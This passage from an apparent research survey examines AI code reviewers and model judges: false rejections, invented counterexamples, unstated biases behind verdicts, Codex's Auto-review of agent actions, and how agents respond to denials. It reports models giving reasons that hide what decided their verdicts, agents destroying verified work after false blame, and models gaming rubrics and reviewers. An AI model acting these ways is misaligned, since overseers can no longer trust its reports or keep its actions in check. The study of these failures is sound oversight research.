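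In 15 responses in the original order, with the verdict before the reason, a model gave a verdict and then reasoning that supported the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, passed a circuit that was supposed to compute one logical function, then noted that it computed the reverse and was buggy. When the models gave the reason first, they got all 15 right.

Mahmud had no prompt that asked for a verdict alone, so this experiment can't show whether writing a reason first is better than giving no reason. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), which preceded their original code-review study, comes closer to testing this. One of its prompts had the model list everything the requirement demanded, mark each item as satisfied or not, and then decide. Another had it describe separately what the program should do and what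 it actually does, then compare the two. In 14 of 18 comparisons, these prompts led to fewer false rejections than asking for a verdict alone. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 28.0% with the checklist and 14.6% with the two descriptions. But that experiment used only correct programs, so a prompt that just made the models more lenient would also have reduced false rejections.

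The results suggest that much of the rejection of sound work comes from the order of the answer, and perhaps from the demand for a fix. They give little evidence that reasoning about the work makes a reviewer too strict.

### Invented counterexamples and fixes that can be run

Requiring a failing input would stop vague complaints about logic, but a model that can't run the program can invent the input, just as CriticGPT reported bugs that did not exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports this problem in an experiment where one model answered a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For programming problems, the judge's instructions required a concrete input and a traced wrong output for a rejection.

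In one case, the critic rightly called the program correct, but the judge rejected it. The judge's stated reason was that the program would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item, and so corrupt the data. The line just above prevented this. The judge also gave two traces of the program's output, which disagreed with each other and with the actual output.

Elasky and colleagues suspected that the demand for a counterexample had encouraged the invention. They removed that demand, along with three other instructions that told the judge to be sceptical, to verify the answer independently and to lean towards acceptance when in doubt. One judge's score rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the answer, but hardly changed when it could also see the critic's opinion. The scale weighs right and wrong answers equally, and a perfect judge scores 1. A judge from another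 model family got worse, partly because it began to produce verdicts the software could not read. The researchers removed all four instructions together, so the effect of the counterexample rule alone is unknown. But the case shows that requiring a counterexample protects an author only if somebody checks it.

Jin and Chen (2026) automated such a test. When a rejection comes with a fix, their filter runs both the original program and the fixed one, using the task's tests and extra inputs that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

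| Original program | Fixed program | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Reverses the rejection, because the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Reverses the rejection, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Upholds the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Lets the reviewer try again up to twice, then upholds the rejection |

Suppose a reviewer claims that a correct function crashes on an empty list and adds a special case that returns zero. If the original already returned zero, the two programs behave identically, and the filter discards the rejection without judging the reviewer's explanation. The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance usually rose by a percentage point or two, because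 a fix that misses the bug may behave just like the buggy program.

A reviewer who has the tests could simply run them on the submission, so Farrag repeated the procedure with only the examples printed in each requirement, which any reviewer could use. On the Python programs, this lowered false rejection from 12.5% to about 8.5%, as much as the full tests did, while false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Most of the reversals came from finding that the program and its fix gave the same outputs, a comparison that doesn't require knowing the right output.

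With the full tests, the filter reversed only 62 of 195 apparent false rejections, a much smaller share than in the original study, partly because many of the other rejections were justified. Farrag examined the 82 cases in which the program and the fix gave different outputs, and found that the requirement supported the fix in 57 and the supposedly correct program in 2.

A reviewer that can run code won't necessarily use that ability this way. Farrag also tried OpenAI's Codex agent, which ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it ran only its own rewritten program, not the one it was reviewing. Codex rejected 18.2% of the correct programs, compared with 8.8% for the six reviewers that couldn't run code.

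### Whether approval becomes the easier answer

Requiring reasons could instead lead reviewers to approve more flawed work. If a reviewer must justify rejections but not approvals, and a bad justification counts against the reviewer, approving is safer whenever a fault is hard to specify.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose training gives a reviewer one point for passing sound work, one point for rejecting faulty work on a true ground, and nothing for anything else. Let *p* be the probability that the work is faulty, given what the reviewer has noticed, and *q* the chance that it would name the fault correctly if there is one. Then:

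expected reward for approving = 1 − p

expected reward for rejecting = p × q

Rejecting has the higher expected reward only if *p*, the probability that the work is faulty, is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *q*), where *q* is the reviewer's chance of naming the fault if there is one. A reviewer that can always name the fault should reject anything more likely faulty than not. One that can name it half the time should reject only when *p* exceeds 67%, and one that can name it a quarter of the time only when *p* exceeds 80%. Reviewers would therefore need to be most certain before rejecting work whose faults are hardest to find. For example, a reviewer that is 75% sure a proof is wrong, but has only a one in four chance of finding the error, has a higher expected reward if it passes the proof.

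The evidence so far doesn't show this happening. In the proof experiment by Kong and colleagues described earlier, the verifier trained to give true reasons rejected slightly more faulty proofs than the one trained on verdicts alone. In the code-review studies, the longest prompt required extra text for a rejection but only one word for an approval, and rejections still went up. But that is a weak test of the argument, because the prompt didn't penalize false reasons.

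Reviewers can lean strongly towards approval even when they have to argue for either verdict, as the critics did in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. The published counts imply that, across five pairs of models, the critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of wrong answers and objected to only 1% to 16% of right ones. When a critic wrongly agreed, it had usually adopted the other model's view of the problem and checked the answer against that. The instructions may have contributed, since they told critics on the programming problems to agree with any reasonable solution. Whatever the cause, the over-strictness in the code-review studies isn't a fixed trait of language models.

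A strict rule about grounds would also remove some correct rejections, and how many depends on the reviewer. Mahmud examined 1,309 correct rejections of buggy hardware modules and found that 94% named the real defect, so the rule would remove few correct rejections by strong reviewers. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41% of them. The weakest judge in the debate experiment, a small Qwen model, was even worse. Depending on the format, 30% to 75% of its correct rejections came without any work that would justify them. This range is rough because a model did the labelling and no human checked it. Whether losing such rejections is good or bad depends on whether a better reviewer is available to look again.

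Models sometimes describe a fault accurately and approve the work anyway. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave models a valid and an impossible version of each of 30 mechanics problems. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In one impossible version, a beam rested on a bed that could push but not pull, and a gauge showed the beam's left end moving down although the other figures meant that it had to lift. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, calculated the answer and reported the problem as solved. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but software that read only the status would have missed it.

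Saving effort can't explain this, because "solved" required several numerical answers and "cannot solve" required none. The response format seems to have mattered more. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models, replacing "cannot solve" with a "flawed" status and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 9 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all 30. Opus 5 rose from 12 to 30, but it had rejected between 23 and 29 in earlier runs with the ordinary prompt, so some of that increase may be chance. Having to give a reason did not discourage rejection here. Three of the four models solved fewer of the valid problems, but none wrongly rejected more than three valid problems. The new label and the request for a reason were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects.

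Approval bias may do more damage when a second model checks the reviewer's reason than during the review itself. Model judges pass more wrong answers when they see fluent reasoning, and they might accept false reasons for a rejection just as readily. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones. More than a third of the answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect passed once a plausible explanation was added.

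The wording of the checker's question may help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), model judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether an explanation was correct, they passed nearly everything, and their ratings barely beat chance at picking out the accurate ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna rated a good explanation above a bad one about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for a weaker judge. For a rejected program, the equivalent question would be whether the named change would make the failing case pass, and the checker could run the program to find out.

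## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided the verdict

Running a rejected program can show whether the fault a reviewer named is real, but not whether that fault led to the rejection. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers saw the ability to give reasons as one of the attractions of model judges. But those reasons reveal much less about a judge if something else decided its verdicts.

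### Swapping the dates on two answers

To test whether reasons are faithful, researchers add or change a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a date or a supposed author, and leave the work itself alone. If the verdict changes, the cue influenced it, and the researchers check whether the stated reason mentions the cue. The method dates from 2023. That year, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured first options but generally gave other reasons for choosing them.

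Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied this test to model judges. They gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and asked it to choose the better answer in each pair and briefly say why. In one run, a note dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950. In another run, the dates were swapped.

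| Dates shown | Chose the first answer | Chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer 2025, second 1950 | 72 | 28 |
| First answer 1950, second 2025 | 42 | 58 |

The first answers won 30 fewer comparisons after the dates were swapped, although their wording was the same. Some verdicts may also have moved in their favor, so GPT-4o must have reversed its verdict on at least 30 pairs and, given the totals, possibly as many as 86.

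None of the explanations mentioned the dates. They cited strengths such as clarity and completeness, which can't have changed between runs. So for at least 30 pairs, the explanations left out something that affected the verdict. In the other pairs, the date may have made no difference, so an explanation that omits it may be faithful.

GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled as an expert's over answers from an unknown source, by 18 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sensitive to dates, but it favoured short stories attributed to humans over those attributed to language models by 22 points, and neither judge ever mentioned a label.

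The prompt's wording, "a brief explanation of why this response is better", may partly explain this omission, because it invites a comparison of the answers rather than an account of how the judge decided. But developers usually ask reviewers for reasons in a similar way, so they can expect the same omissions.

### Influence without mention, and mention without influence

In a larger experiment, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges with six kinds of label: the date, the source, and the author's supposed age, gender, ethnicity and education. The reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% of the time for stories. These results show how differently the judges behaved:

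| Judge | Label and material | Net shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Recent or old, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or language model, stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Recent or old, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author, factual answers | 3 | 46% |
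| Gemma 3 27B | Black or white author, factual answers | 0 | 25% |

A judge that always followed the label would have a shift of 100. Claude 3 Haiku came fairly close when the label was a story's date, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it had little or no net effect on their verdicts. Someone who only searched the reasons for suspicious words would have worried about Gemma and Qwen and missed Claude's preference for recent stories.

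Most of these judges are now old, and some simple cues no longer sway newer ones. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie all 1,200 times when only the position of the answers differed. It and GPT-5.5 still favoured answers that displayed citations, but they often wrote in their reasons that the cited answers were better supported. They also sometimes mentioned citations when they declared a tie, although the citations had not decided those verdicts.

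It can also be hard to say which cues should be irrelevant. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* by comparing human listeners with models that judge recorded speech. They tested six judges, five of which compare recordings in pairs and give reasons. A judge unaffected by a change to a recording would prefer the changed version about 50% of the time, counting a tie as half.

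| Change to the recording | Judges' preference for it | Listeners' preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Fuller wording, same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 53.1% | 40.7% |

Listeners also liked the louder recordings, but turning up the volume does not improve the speech. The judges preferred fuller wording much more strongly than people did. Length alone did not explain this preference, because the shorter sentence did not win even when the researchers repeated it or padded it with silence.

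The judges rarely identified these changes in their reasons. One judge used no direct words for loudness, and at most a few percent of reasons included words about fuller wording. The judges mostly wrote about naturalness and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Huo and colleagues call the reasons underspecified but do not claim they were unfaithful, because the search covered only particular words and "prosody" can cover several properties of a recording. Either way, the reasons would do little to help a developer find out why a judge preferred one recording.

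### Can a model report how it decided?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that we should expect these failures. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts the words of a plausible explanation. This second run has no record of the calculations behind the first output, so the explanation cannot report them. Asking for the output and explanation together may improve the output, but the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar gives the example of lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real, and it answered that they were.

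Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, reject a model's account of its own creative writing as introspection. They do accept a minimal case of introspection, in which a model correctly worked out its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

Lack of access can't be the whole explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted reasons in the text that models write for themselves before answering. In one task, three models listed the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They normally included Einstein more than 99% of the time, but usually left him out after the researchers inserted a reason to avoid him. The researchers then asked, in the same conversation, why Einstein was missing.

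When the planted reason was absurd, such as hatred of humans, the models admitted its influence in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. When it was plausible, they admitted it in 14% to 71%. In the other cases they gave respectable explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, even though the real reason was written in their own reasoning. A reviewer with a bad reason for rejecting work might do the same.

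Other experiments suggest that models have a little self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, although models predicted their own behaviour poorly on long tasks such as writing a story. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

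Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for taking self-explanations seriously. They asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models, acting as observers, then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, once without seeing its explanation and once after seeing it. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction, which they measured like this:

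gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of an observer's errors that the explanation removes. If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, errors fall from 30% to 20%, a gain of 33%. Over 7,000 cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model.

But explanations by other models worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations of the same answers by other companies' models. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation, and little from a model's special knowledge of itself.

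Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The principle was a reasonable one to cite, but it evidently hadn't decided either verdict. Mayne and colleagues' results support reading a reviewer's explanations to understand its general behaviour, but not relying on any one of them.

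### Objections to the tests

In their July position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also doubt that self-explanations are faithful. However, they argue that the usual tests, which change the input and watch the output, don't suit language models. Models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed verdict may be random. A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. And models may rely on what they already know instead of the input. For example, a model may still classify the sentiment of a text after researchers delete every word that expresses it.

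These objections apply less to the label experiments than to tests that delete words. Both runs in *The Silent Judge* contained the same answers and the same two dates, so the edit was minimal. Random reversals should also be equally common in both directions. Even if GPT-4o had reversed itself on 86 pairs, a net shift of 30 would be more than three standard deviations from zero. By contrast, Gemini's shift of 4 points when the researchers changed the dates on stories could easily be chance.

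The objections are more serious for individual rejections. If a reviewer passes a program after the author fixes the line it cited, the fix may have changed the verdict, or the reviewer may have given a different answer by chance. Submitting both versions several times would help show which happened.

Mayne and colleagues worry that tests with hidden cues work only on models that the cues can influence, so the tests reveal less as models learn to ignore familiar cues. A new reviewer that passes all the old tests may be faithful, or it may respond to cues that nobody has tried.

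### Making reasons come before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a way to tie verdicts more closely to reasons. They had five small open models judge pairs of summaries. The models saw either no labels, correct labels attributing each summary to a language model or to older software, swapped labels, a meaningless badge of credibility, or swapped labels followed by a correction. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither deserved to win.

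Judges that gave a verdict with a short explanation changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after the correction. Even when a label didn't change the verdict, it often changed the explanation.

In the proposed remedy, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with a quotation or a reference to the text. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and the total scores decide the verdict. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdicts after the correction in only 5% to 22% of cases.

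Making judges consider the same four criteria without fixing the evidence first barely helped, as they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. It also made them easier to fool with padding. Adding redundant text to a summary moved 9% to 14% of their verdicts in that summary's favour, compared with 4% to 11% for ordinary judges and at most 2% for judges with fixed evidence. A list of criteria may just give a judge more ways to praise a summary it already prefers.

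Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals. Judges with fixed evidence declared far more ties. Ties were correct for equivalent summaries, but a reviewer that has to pass or reject a program can't declare one. Because the judges saw the labels while they wrote their notes, a label could still have influenced which evidence they chose.

Removing a cue is safer than asking a judge to ignore it. Huo and colleagues recommend equalizing the volume of recordings and trimming silence before a model judges them. The equivalent in code review would be hiding which model wrote a change. That would rule out one influence the reviewer might have left out of its stated reasons, though it wouldn't make those reasons more faithful in general.

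### Justified rejections and honest ones

Suppose a reviewer rejects the faulty greatest-common-divisor function because the style looks like a rival model's, and finds a failing input only when someone asks for a reason. The rejection is not honest, because the stated reason did not produce it, but the function is still wrong and should be rejected. Merging it to make up for the reviewer's motive would only harm its users.

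Conversely, a reviewer can misread a sound function, reject it and accurately report what it thought was wrong, so the rejection is honest but unjustified.

For deciding whether one piece of work should pass, whether the stated reason justifies the verdict matters more than whether it led to the verdict. An input that makes the work fail proves the same defect no matter who supplies it or why. Sarkar makes a related point that users of a model that writes spreadsheet formulas mostly need to know what a formula does and whether it is correct, not how the model came to write it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That seems right for reasons people have to take on trust, but too strong for reasons they can check.

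Faithfulness therefore matters most when the stated reason is vague. When GPT-4o wrote that one answer was clearer than another, little supported the verdict beyond its own assertion, and its hidden preference for recent dates was a good reason to doubt it. If GPT-4o had quoted a false statement from the losing answer, the preference would have mattered much less.

The fault must also be serious enough to justify rejecting anyone's work. One rejection, however well supported, cannot show that the reviewer applies the same standard to everyone.

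Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a case where the stated reason did not decide the verdict. They had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail of an application at a time. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

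Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The debt ratio was accurate in both explanations, so someone who checked only the rejection would have found a true and apparently sensible reason. They would have had to compare the two decisions to see the inconsistency.

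An author whose work has a real fault can still have a fair complaint if the reviewer passes the same fault in other authors' work. The complaint is a reason to re-examine the work the reviewer passed, not to merge the faulty function.

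## What a rejected model does with the reasons it is given

The model that wrote the faulty function has to repair it whatever led the reviewer to reject it, and a reason should make that easier. But the model may fix only what the reviewer mentioned, or damage correct work because the reviewer was mistaken. It may also learn little beyond what that reviewer looks for.

### Denials in OpenAI's Codex

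OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to Auto-review, a second Codex agent that decides for them.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation as of May 2026, the reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript of the session, with the user's messages, the working agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their output. It does not see the agent's private reasoning. It can look for missing context without changing anything, but rarely does.

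After a denial, Codex returns the reviewer's rationale to the working agent and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The agent may continue only if it finds a materially safer way. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. If a review times out, Codex reports this separately and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

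The user can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Codex keeps transcripts of the review sessions, so users can study past decisions before changing the rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised a review check for its coding agents in October, so some of these details may have changed since May.

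*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

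That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rationale helped, because Trębacz and colleagues do not report what Codex does after a denial without one. It also doesn't show how many denials were right. If the reviewer blocks a harmless command and Codex reaches the same result by a slower route, the case still looks like a success.

### Reasons compared with a bare denial

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, compared denials with and without reasons. Their agents handled customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies, and a program checked each action against formal rules before it ran. In one condition, the agent learned only that its action had not gone ahead. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks in both conditions:

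| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later met the rule and ran | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents that received reasons wasted fewer attempts. One small model's attempts per denied action fell from about 1.9 to 1.4. The agents also more often met the missing requirement and then carried out the action properly. Most denied actions still never went ahead, though some shouldn't have, such as cancelling a customer's ticket when the airline's rules didn't allow it. The increase in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

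The reasons in Sankar and colleagues' experiment were unusually good because the program named the rule that had produced the denial. A language model that writes a reason after its verdict may not name what actually produced it, so these results are probably close to the best that a short reason can do for agents of this size.

### True reasons that would not reverse the denial

A reason can be true and faithful and still leave the author no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact alone rules them out. A model correctly explains that their assets are too high. If they bring their assets under the limit and reapply, the housing authority will turn them down because of the home.

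The study turned seven sets of rules, on access to computer systems and eligibility for US benefits, into programs that decide every case exactly. Twenty language models explained 210 denials that had several reasons, and the smaller models also explained 210 that had only one. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited. The programs then checked whether changing those facts, without changing the request, could have reversed the denial.

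A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are, when no smaller part of the set would. Changing the cited facts can reverse the denial only if they include at least one fact from every reason. The family was denied for two reasons, having assets above the limit and owning a suitable home, so an explanation has to cite both. If two reasons share a fact, citing that fact may be enough. But in six of the seven rule systems, citing a single true reason was almost never enough when several applied.

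When a denial had several reasons, the five frontier models cited enough facts that changing them could reverse the denial 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. The frontier models' average was 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, the person would still have been denied however they changed the facts cited.

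These figures are generous because an explanation counts as successful if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation didn't include that change. When 13 models addressed the person directly, only 8% to 56% of their explanations, depending on the model, contained advice that worked as written.

This helps explain why the study's model judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked only about correctness. Most of the explanations cited a real reason, and a judge of correctness doesn't need to look for reasons that an explanation leaves out.

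An AI reviewer's standard is rarely as exact as the fixed rules behind these denials, but the same problem arises when a program has two bugs. A reviewer that stops at the first bug can give a true reason for rejecting the program, then reject it again for the second bug after the author fixes the first. In a system like Codex, which stops after three denials in a row, an author with four separate faults to fix might never learn about the fourth. The study also found that simply asking for every rule behind the denial helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

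### When the criticism is false

A rejected model also needs to recognize bad reasons, but models tend to concede. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, studied a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 both proposed biological hypotheses and criticized them. A judge model identified 332 separate demands in the criticism. The proposer conceded 61% of them, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%.

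Nobody had tested the hypotheses experimentally, so the study can't show whether these concessions improved them. Reruns from the same opening hypotheses give some reason to doubt that they did. Without criticism, the system ended with the same biological mechanisms each time. With one round of criticism, 58% to 76% of the matching hypotheses differed between reruns. The critic evidently wasn't steering the proposer towards a single better explanation, though several may have been equally good.

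In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the criticism is definitely false. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent either inherited correct work or first completed and verified it. The agent was then told, in a message or a project file, that this work had caused a later problem. It had evidence that supported the work but no way to settle the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. The researchers measured the damage by replaying events that depended on the work and counting the failures.

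In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. No replacement existed, and removing the certificate would have cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and acted on it, as Qwen 3.5 9B did in 95% of its damaging runs. Stronger models damaged correct work less often, but in 59% of the damaging runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the model had already cited the evidence that supported the work.

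The researchers then told two of the models to present new evidence, checkable in the workspace, before undoing verified work. Damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. This rule also demands checkable grounds, but the agent that did the work enforces it instead of the system. However, every accusation in the test was false, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would lead an agent to dismiss a true complaint whose evidence lay outside the workspace.

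The accusations came from colleagues and project files, not AI reviewers, but they resembled the vaguest reasons on the five-level scale because they blamed the work without including anything the agent could test. If an accuser had supplied an input that supposedly made the code fail, the agent could have run it and found that the code did not fail.

Even a model that can check a claim may not act on the result. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) had models judge a proposed answer in one trial and solve the problem after seeing that answer in another. Models adopted answers they had rejected at rates of 93% to 100% on a set of logic problems and as high as 99.4% on scientific problems.

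Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a suggestion with an equation. For a suggested answer and one alternative, take the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the suggested answer:

log-odds after the suggestion = *w* × log-odds before + push

The push is the effect of the suggestion itself. A model that updated rationally would have a *w* of 1, because hearing a suggestion is no reason to discount what it already believed. On arithmetic problems, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65.

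Suppose a model gives the right answer a 90% chance and a wrong one 10%, so the wrong answer's log-odds are −2.2. Someone then suggests the wrong answer, and this push adds 1 to its log-odds. If *w* is 1, the wrong answer's chance rises to 23%. If *w* is 0.4, the original log-odds are discounted to −0.9 before the push is added, so the chance rises to 53% and the model now prefers the wrong answer. The discount raises the log-odds by 1.3 and the push raises them by 1, and neither alone would have changed which answer the model prefers.

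The same study found that models more readily accept the kinds of mistakes they tend to make. A reviewer built on the same model as the author is therefore a risky source of corrections, especially since reviewers sometimes propose fixes that break correct code. Running both the original and the revised program is safer than asking the author which is better.

### Whether reasons give away the standard

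The objection to detailed reasons is that each one reveals part of the reviewer's standard. A model optimizing only for approval can then satisfy that part and neglect the rest, and better reasons make this easier.

Models trained against critics and rubrics have learned to game them. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model learned to satisfy its rubrics at the expense of qualities the rubrics left out, and another model learned to write little but "Thought Process:". But both models learned from rewards, not from explanations of why their work was rejected, so withholding reasons would not have prevented either result.

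Keeping a reviewer's reasons secret protects its standard mainly when the author has few attempts. Suppose an author knows that the reviewer has one hidden requirement, and 1,024 possibilities are equally likely. Each bare verdict can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so finding the requirement takes about ten verdicts, while a clear reason could reveal it in one. Ten verdicts are a lot for an author who gets three attempts at a pull request, but even a short training experiment can use tens of thousands, so secrecy offers little protection there. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops after repeated denials partly to discourage the agent from gaming its reviewer.

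To measure how much harm the reasons themselves do, researchers would have to give reasons to some models and only verdicts to others, then assess both groups on qualities the reasons didn't cover. Sankar and colleagues' experiment comes fairly close. A separate model judged whether agents had broken the company's full written policy, which included requirements that the formal rules left out. It found breaches in 5.6% of tasks when denials came without reasons and 6.5% when they came with reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. So agents that knew which rule they had broken did not clearly behave worse in other ways. But the agents received only a few denials per task and were not trained on them, and the judge made mistakes.

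### Keeping some criteria back

One option is for the reviewer to explain each rejection but keep other tests in reserve. In the greatest-common-divisor example, the reviewer can report that the function returns 12 for 18 and 12. If the author only adds a special case for that pair, the function will still fail a reserved test with 27 and 18, returning 18 when the correct answer is 9. If the author fixes the loop, the function will pass both tests.

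When work fails a hidden test, the reviewer must either reject it without explanation or reveal the test, which lets the author prepare for it. A reviewer of code can reveal the failing input and replace it with a new one, because new inputs for a function are very easy to generate. Every rejection then comes with a reason the author can check, and the next test is still unknown. A reviewer of essays has far fewer independent things to test and would soon run out.

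The reviewer can also tell the author everything wrong with the work without publishing every rule it applies. An author whose program has two bugs needs to know about both, but not about the forty checks the program passed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* acknowledges that in access control, even naming every reason for a denial could help an attacker learn the policy. For benefits, it recommends giving applicants every reason, or at least telling them that more than one applies, because they lose time and money if they fix one problem and are then denied again. An honest model with a blocked pull request is more like a benefits applicant than an attacker, although a company can't always be sure that its models are honest.

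### Full reasons for the auditor, shorter ones for the author

Another reply is to vary the amount of detail by recipient. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approver for coding agents along these lines. It first runs each command in an isolated workspace that it can restore. A model then reads a report of the files that changed, any secrets the command read and any connections it attempted. If the model blocks the command, the system undoes the changes and gives the agent a short reason that names the harm without quoting the secrets.

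In one case, a user asked for a database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. The approver saw the database shrink from 32 to 20 kilobytes with no backup and blocked the command for data loss. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. In another case, a deployment tool overwrote a source file. After the block, the agent copied the files to the right place itself. In both cases, the agent could finish the task safely without seeing the full report.

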